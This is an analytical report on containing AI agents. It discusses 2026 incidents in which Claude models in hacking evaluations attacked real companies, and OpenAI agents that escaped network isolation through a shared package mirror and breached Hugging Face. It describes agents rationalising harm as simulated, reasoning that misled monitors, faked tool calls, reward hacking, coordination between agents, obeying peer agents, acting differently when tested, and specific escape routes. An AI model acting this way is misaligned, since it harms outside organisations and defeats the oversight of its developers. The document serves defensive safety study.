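To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that at least one harmful action is available to it. They accept that an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though not zero, and that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think such verification won't help with a machine that takes the state of the whole world as its input.

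The theorem doesn't imply that any particular agent is impossible to judge. A checker could fail on HaltHarm and still be right about every program anyone wants to run. But nobody has such a checker for language models.

### Refusing or limiting without predicting

The theorem doesn't cover a container that may refuse harmless programs, since Control has to allow them all. Such a container could spend an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and refuse to run it if it found none. It would refuse HaltHarm for many choices of *T*, including some where *T* runs forever and HaltHarm would never do any harm. Its only mistakes would be refusals of harmless programs. Auto mode makes the opposite compromise, blocking very few harmless commands but letting about a sixth of the overeager ones through.

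Alternatively, the container can limit a program without determining whether it is harmful. HaltHarm's harmful step fails in a sandbox that gives it no way to affect anyone, whether or not *T* finishes. Similarly, a harness can stop every program after a million steps without determining whether it would have stopped by itself.

Alfonseca and colleagues point out that completely isolating a superintelligence could mean giving up its enormous benefits. A coding agent's work also has to leave the sandbox, and the developer then has to judge whether the repaired auth.ts is harmful. But the developer doesn't need a checker that works on every possible program. If this file is too complicated to verify, the developer can reject it and have the agent write a simpler one.

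## Agents that reason about whether their situation is real

Training shapes how an agent responds to what it believes its situation to be. An agent that would refuse to attack a real company may attack one it believes is part of an exercise. It may also behave well in a test because it has recognized that it is being tested. Researchers found signs of both in 2026.

### Four exercises that reached real companies

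On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day, the company found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had entered an outside organization's real systems.

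In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the test environment, built by an outside company, Irregular, was connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its public products.

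The review missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access and, among them, a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This turned up no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four:

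| Model | Why the agent looked elsewhere | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | It took credentials, downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted records | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access to the company's system |
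| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry | Its malicious package ran on 15 outside machines, and it used credentials stolen from one to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |

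Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most damaging of the first three, because the agent obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions. The registry removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour.

The Opus 4.6 agent had tried to abandon its task as soon as it realized the target was gone. The command for giving up failed because of a mistake in the harness, and the agent tried seven more times during the run.

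### Three ways to misjudge a real target

Mythos 5 reached the internet around the 30th of its 1,881 actions. It soon decided to publish the malicious package, but publishing it took more than 1,300 further actions. The registry required an email address, and the agent thought it needed a phone number to get one. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number.

Early on, the agent remarked that the registry's defenses against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and not okay. But it convinced itself again that the setting was staged, partly because it didn't recognize the real organizations that vouched for its secure connections, and partly because the computers' clocks were set to 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors.

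The internal research model investigated more carefully, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real before concluding that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

When researchers replayed the run and interrupted the attack with questions, Opus 4.7 correctly answered 89% of the time that the target was a real company. But it also answered 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. It assumed that a company with the right name that it could reach from the exercise must have agreed to take part.

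### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had false information about their environment, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as simulated. The company was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It admitted relying too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it now saw two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. The other was recklessness, in which they were willing to risk serious harm to finish a narrow task.

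Some evidence of bias comes from a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each tool result from the incident by itself. The copies took 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the agent had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the agent had read that the exercise had no internet access and the copies had not. That information gave the agent some reason to interpret the same results differently.

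The replays are stronger evidence of recklessness. Researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without the added signs. Telling it bluntly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

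A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system. But a notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator cut it to zero.

The replays also suggest that the research model's decision to stop was lucky. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognized the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the same reasoning carried over from one action to the next, it might never stop.

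Anthropic's two explanations are compatible. A properly closed network would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models believed. The alignment problems explain why the models did so little to limit the damage once that protection had failed.

### When a 2% chance is too high

An agent doesn't have to conclude that a target is real before it has good reason to stop. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 situations like the agent's are simulations. It then finds a security certificate that is 20 times likelier to appear on the real internet than in a simulation. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of reality by 20:

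odds that the target is real = (1 / 999) × 20 = 20 / 999.

The chance its situation is real is therefore 20 / (20 + 999), or about 2%, so the agent should still think it is almost certainly in a simulation.

Now suppose that completing the exercise is worth 1, while attacking a real company would do 100 units of harm. The expected value of attacking is

1 − 0.0196 × 100 ≈ −0.96,

so the agent should refrain. With these stakes, any chance above 1% is too high. Before it found the certificate, the chance was only 0.1%, and attacking had an expected value of 0.9.

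In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When researchers asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. If the potential harm were 100 times the benefit, a 5% chance would be a clear reason to stop, and even 2% would be enough. When Mythos 5 admitted that real harm was possible and researchers challenged it in this way, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

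An agent should also combine evidence across clues. If it starts with a 0.1% probability that its situation is real, three independent clues, each 20 times more likely if the situation is real than if it isn't, should raise that probability to 89%. An agent that dismisses each clue as a detail added for realism will stay at 0.1%.

Test designers add realistic names, certificates and websites, which weaken the evidence an agent could use to tell a test from reality. A perfect simulation would leave no such evidence. An agent can therefore reason well and still be unable to tell, and it then has to rely on how it weighs a small chance of serious harm.

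Nobody knows the true odds or the exact harm in such a case. If the harm were only ten times the benefit, attacking at 2% would come out ahead. But an agent can usually stop and report the problem instead, without settling whether its world is real. When researchers changed the instructions to let the internal research model give up without penalty if its environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

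### Agents that recognize a test

The opposite problem arises when an agent correctly suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean the model was certain, or that the thought changed its behavior each time.

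Hiding every sign of a test is difficult. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding agents on a simulated island without assigning them a task. The researchers isolated each agent from the simulator's source code, the other runs and the internet. Some agents still inferred from directory names that they were in an experiment.

An agent that mistakes reality for a simulation may cause harm just when its other limits have failed. Recognizing a test is harmless in itself, but it makes the test less informative about containment. The results will make the agent look safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and may make it look more dangerous than it is if it treats a simulation as permission to do anything.

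Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better in one experiment when told that it was in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice describes the results as tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its good behavior on obvious traps may not extend to less obvious ones.

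To see how far this could distort a test, suppose an agent cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured rate will be

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%.

If an agent suspects a test in only 20% of its ordinary work, it will cheat in about 29% of that work. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an agent could pass a test comfortably yet cheat more than three times as often at work.

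There is also evidence of the reverse effect. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that recreated parts of OpenAI's July incident, describes a run in which the open model GLM 5.2 decided it was in an artificial test of its abilities and therefore tried creative solutions outside the permitted scope. The study doesn't attribute the misbehavior it observed mainly to such suspicion, but reports that the suspicion probably affected the results.

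Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated the hacking exercises in simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. That belief was correct, and the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these results don't show how often the models would do the same to real people.

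Such results still matter because a model can say that nothing is real and be wrong, as Mythos 5 did while it was attacking a real company. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model makes this claim.

An agent may also be able to reach real systems during a test. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that the fictional company was simulated, but wrongly extended that conclusion to the registry and the machines that installed its package. OpenAI's agents also knew they were in an evaluation when they attacked a real company.

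To correct for an agent's suspicion that its situation isn't real, developers would need to know how that suspicion changes its behavior. Such suspicion shaped a choice more often in Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts (43%) than in those of Opus 5.5 (36%) or Opus 5 (32%). As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made these choices better or worse, or by how much.

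### Checking what a model believes

Reading an agent's written reasoning is the simplest way to find out what it believes, but the text may be incomplete or biased. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because the agent kept describing its targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%.

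Asking the model directly is also unreliable, because its stated belief depends partly on who it is told will read the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read.

Researchers can look inside a model with an Anthropic tool that translates its activations, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text, into a paragraph of ordinary language. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, but the tool's translation described a real one. The agent explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the translation indicated that something was real.

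A second tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text, although the agent wrote no such words there.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The translation tool can produce false details, and a description of a "real" page might reflect how the page looked rather than what the model had concluded. Anthropic considers the findings inconclusive on their own. Its researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

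Demand for such tools is growing. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning may also become less useful, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

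For containment, it may be more useful to find out what evidence makes an agent stop than to determine what it believes. The replays partly answered that question without a theory of belief. Mythos 5 would say that a target might be real and attack it anyway, so its doubts wouldn't reliably have stopped it, even if a monitor had detected them accurately.

### Deception, honesty and acting as if it matters

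There is a good case for not telling agents when some tests are tests. Fable 5.2's 7% cheating rate is a poor guide to how it behaves when nobody mentions a benchmark. Uncertainty about whether it is being tested might also restrain a badly motivated agent, since it couldn't tell a real opportunity from a trap.

But a false statement about the agent's environment can make a failure of isolation more dangerous, because the agent is less likely to recognize that its actions have real effects. Suppose an agent would normally put the odds at 99 to 1 in favor of being in a simulation, and being told that it has no internet access raises them to 990 to 1. If the connection is in fact open, the same certificate that would have raised the agent's estimate of the chance that its situation is real to 17% raises it to only 2%.

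Lying to agents in tests also makes true warnings less believable. The clearest way to stop Mythos 5 from publishing its package was to tell it flatly that the host was real. If developers routinely make such statements falsely in tests, agents may learn to ignore them, and a true warning could then fail in an emergency. The deception also becomes less useful as agents get better at recognizing tests.

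Developers can often avoid lying to an agent without announcing that it is being tested. They can leave the question open and tell the agent accurately which systems it may touch. An agent with a clear list of targets can attack a simulated company without deciding whether every other computer is real. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to confirm that the exercise has a solution.

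Instructions can become less effective as a run continues. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it, immediately before its next action, to stay within the named systems, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. A single sentence at the start of a run lasting thousands of actions is therefore weak protection.

Training might make caution last longer. In its published principles, Anthropic tells Claude to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, and says it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". One way to teach this is to give the model a task it can't complete within the rules and reward it only for accepting failure.

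Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a version trained without them, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. A copy trained on a broader set of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior by saying that the website or program was fake. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". It was right that it was in a sandbox, which makes the habit hard to notice in training. The habit became less common as training went on, so the rewards didn't consistently encourage it. But Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may bias models toward assuming that they are in one.

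An agent that acts as if consequences are real may refuse to attack anything, which would make it useless in a hacking exercise. Clear permission to attack particular targets mostly solves this problem. Of the two approaches, setting honest limits and training agents to be cautious has the stronger case. Concealment should be reserved for tests that need it, and false claims about isolation should be ruled out. But the training is far from complete, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did severe harm in nearly a third of the simulated exercises.

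## How OpenAI's agents got past network isolation in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had closed the direct connection, but its agents got around the restriction. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, agents had reached real companies over connections that nobody knew were open. Many of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task but continued. The incident therefore tested the models' policies as well as the network's limits.

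### A closed network with one exception

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. The agents in the hacking tests had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them from communicating with one another. The only network access they were allowed was to Artifactory, an internal mirror with internet access, so that they could install software packages. Many agents shared the same credential for it.

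On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but left a file on the service in the process. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. The credential OpenAI had given them already let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

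| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory | No known response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in how Artifactory fetched files | A team noticed around this time, but no wider response followed |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access through a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
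| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Regained internet access and started a new message board | None |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

On July 9, an agent broke out of its container and took control of the virtual machine around it. It then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it. The agent got out by exploiting Artifactory, which had internet access.

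Some of the early activity was not an escape, because OpenAI had allowed some training runs in May to use the web through a controlled cache. Agents in one of these runs found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to set up a relay on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, but it is another case of permitted access allowing much more than its designers intended.

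### The attack and the missed warnings

On July 10, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to start running their own commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access in several of the company's computing clusters. They ran code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

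Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out on July 20, a day after an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory nearly eight weeks earlier.

Better detection alone might not have prevented the attack, because some of OpenAI's staff already had evidence of the problem. On June 27, they traced suspicious network scanning to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the leaders handling the outage still didn't understand why the message board mattered.

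In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without patching a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. On July 19, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of one of Artifactory's containers, then spread through the connected systems. Kernel flaws are the usual weakness of containers. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe an agent breaking through a hypervisor.

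### Why the agents kept going

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden flag. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but, according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it.

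Impossible tasks may not explain all of that difference. An agent that solves its task stops working, so one that can't has more time to explore and find the message board. OpenAI also found that participation could rise with reasoning effort, the amount of text an agent may generate while working on a problem. Some agents in these tests had far higher limits than OpenAI's customers get.

The agents kept trying partly because of how they were trained. In a separate July account of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI reported that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a sandbox's limits, but the new one often kept trying. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had also been trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

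Training had also sometimes rewarded this model for breaking rules. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent explored the system, found that its browser had excessive privileges, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader rewarded it. This reward hacking gave the model practice in getting past the limits of its environment.

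OpenAI found that unauthorized probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI thinks this began when the model generalized from exercises in which it was allowed to work with other agents.

A rising trend doesn't prove that the rewards caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that they may have contributed. But Anthropic's experiment makes this explanation more plausible, because training on 80 flawed tasks produced a model that tended to break out of simulated sandboxes.

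The research model had also trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages, but the model kept what it had learned from using them. A model trained in a sandbox with a leak may therefore look for similar leaks elsewhere, even after the original is fixed.

### What outside investigators found

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

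The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of starting the board, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended method. The task instructions had warned that other methods would fail, and the paper describing ExploitGym mentioned such a check. OpenAI's version didn't include one, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

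Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive a check that didn't exist, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about it. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives, including these:

| What the agent wanted | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
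| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators also report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve by the intended method. OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 22%, perhaps because ExploitGym's grader accepted flags that agents had obtained in other ways.

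A desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could help the rest of the group. One with a large remaining budget considered ending its run early to send back information about the scorer. It believed it would be disqualified because it had already seen its flag, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." It had little to lose by giving up a task it expected to fail, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the others. Designs such as BoMAI, which depend on each agent pursuing only its own reward, would not be safe with agents like these.

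Many agents had misgivings about the attack but seldom stopped because of them. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face until a different agent posted "GO", which it took as authorization. The second agent had no authority to approve this, so the case resembles the failures in multi-agent CaMeL, where one agent treats another's message as a trusted instruction. A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

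Agents also found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts OpenAI shared.

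### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which left out the training runs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received dated from July 7 or later. They couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

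The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze most of them. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the classification of motives, which the investigators had little time to check. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model, but the investigators don't report how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched, so their evidence can't establish whether the research model was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol.

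### The agents that declined

Some agents found the message board and declined to join. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". Other agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents that did join sometimes set limits. One asked the group whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

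More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part in the attack. Some agents refused, which is evidence that the models' training still had some influence, though far too little to contain the group. An agent that refused couldn't stop the others from using a method that one of them had posted.

OpenAI had run the tests without most of the safeguards it uses in its products. Some of those safeguards would have defeated the purpose, since a classifier that blocks hacking would also block a hacking test. But OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, which could have run without interfering, and it hadn't connected them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

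After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and harness OpenAI uses in its products than with the brief, general instructions it uses for research models. These changes don't require retraining the model.

But the result is preliminary. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, and it changed the instructions and the harness together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Its technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. OpenAI's wording, "could fall," also allows for smaller reductions in other cases.

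If the reduction had applied to every agent on the message board, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven would have found flaws more slowly and might never have formed a group. But the attack on Hugging Face spread when other agents copied one agent's discovery, so a few could still have done serious damage.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked all outbound network access from the affected research environment, removed Artifactory from it, and required a microVM for every workload there. It then designed a more permanent arrangement in which high-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another service, although some may use a cache for specific tasks. Separate controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster enforce this ban, and others are meant to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also using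 its models to search for weaknesses in the research environment.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. When staff are paged about the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. That rule might well have stopped the test on June 27, when staff had found the message board but decided to continue.

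OpenAI is rewarding models in training for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. Each of these behaviors corresponds to something the agents did in July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused some training for that period. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

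### The September escape

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of name lookups and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours.

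OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

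Detection had improved. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. In September, the alert came after 15 minutes. But the response was still too slow, and the model ran for several times longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed its staff to rule out a false alarm.

The network controls had failed again in a similar way, through a service that sandboxes often need. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, says the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack "proved insufficient". That is fair for the system as a whole, but some of the upgrades may still have helped, since OpenAI hasn't published how many other attempts the new controls stopped.

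Other incidents provide less evidence about the repairs. On July 29, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured exercise had given its models internet access, and that one had attacked a real website whose address matched the fictional target's. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer, possibly before the repairs were in place. In one case, they found keys to Department of Education data but obtained only public information.

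The September escape is also a poor test of the changes to training, because the published accounts don't establish whether the model had received the new training or how often it would have tried to escape without it. To find out whether the training works, OpenAI would need to give the same impossible tasks to models with and without it, in a sandbox with a known weakness, and compare how often each stops instead of trying to escape.

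## Combining the two approaches

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by changing both the network around its agents and the way it trains them. Two layers should help, because a breach then requires both an agent that tries to get out and a boundary that fails. They help less if they tend to fail together.

### When two layers multiply

Suppose an agent tries to break out of its sandbox in 1 of 1,000 runs, and the boundary fails in 1 of 100 attempts. A million runs then include 1,000 attempts and 10 breaches:

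1,000,000 × (1 / 1,000) × (1 / 100) = 10.

This is correct only if 1 in 100 is the failure rate for the agents that try to get out. A company might instead measure the rate by ordering a random sample of its agents to attack the boundary. Suppose 2% of the agents can find holes and get out in half of their attempts, while the rest never get out. The measured failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, as before. But if the agents that try on their own are the ones able to find holes, half of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and the company has 500 breaches instead of 10 even though both measurements were accurate.

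The same problem can make training look more useful than it is. If the 1,000 attempts come from a random mix of agents, 20 come from agents that can find holes, and those 20 cause all 10 breaches. Training that stopped only the other 980 attempts would cut attempts by 98% and prevent no breaches.

A company therefore needs to know how often agents succeed when they try without being told to. Anthropic's Siren tests can't measure this because their sandboxes contain deliberate weaknesses.

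### What makes the layers fail together

A more capable agent is more likely to find a way out and use it. The Trail of Bits researcher quoted by Schneier had suspected that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber would escape a standard virtual machine, and found that "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". Even running the machine with a display gave the agent more software to attack. A failure rate measured with an older model may therefore be far too low for a newer, more capable one.

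Persistence also matters because an agent that makes 100 attempts in one run, each with an independent 1% chance of success, escapes 63% of the time.

Agents can do more damage if they share their discoveries. If 100 agents each try once, with a 1% chance of finding a hole, and keep what they learn to themselves, the average is one breach. If they share a message board, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a hole, and then all 100 can use it, which raises the average to 63 breaches.

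Discoveries can also outlast the agents that make them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running a different model in a separate test on July 19 found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

Shared software can undo the benefit of extra layers. Suppose three controls each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if all three take their access rules from one server, and agents can take over that server 1 time in 1,000, all three fail together about 1 time in 1,000. A fourth control that relied on the same server would make almost no difference.

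Models can create the same kind of link. A classifier built from the same model as the agent may misjudge the same text the agent does. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although nobody had yet seen one outside experiments. One such injection could change the behavior of many agents at once.

OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation. It also recommends that companies keep testing their defenses by having AI agents attack them. A defense that passed a test last month may fail after a few small changes that seemed unrelated to security.

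### Which mechanisms address which threats

In the table below, "bounds" means that a mechanism, if it works, limits the damage whatever the agent decides to do. "Rarer" means that it only reduces how often the harm happens. "Persuasion of staff" means that an agent talks an employee into giving it more access.

| Mechanism | User error | Prompt injection | Reward hacking | Deliberate escape | Persuasion of staff |
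|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine isolation | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds damage to other systems | Bounds | No effect |
| Network limits or an air gap | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds damage to other systems | Bounds | No effect |
| Approval by several people | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer |
| Filtering knowledge | No effect | Rarer, for attacks that need the missing knowledge | No effect | Rarer | No effect |
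| Short-term incentives | No effect | No effect | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer |
| Protected planning | No effect | Bounds the agent's actions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training, instructions and classifiers | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer | Rarer |

The entries for short-term incentives are the most speculative, because researchers have barely tested these designs against escape or persuasion.

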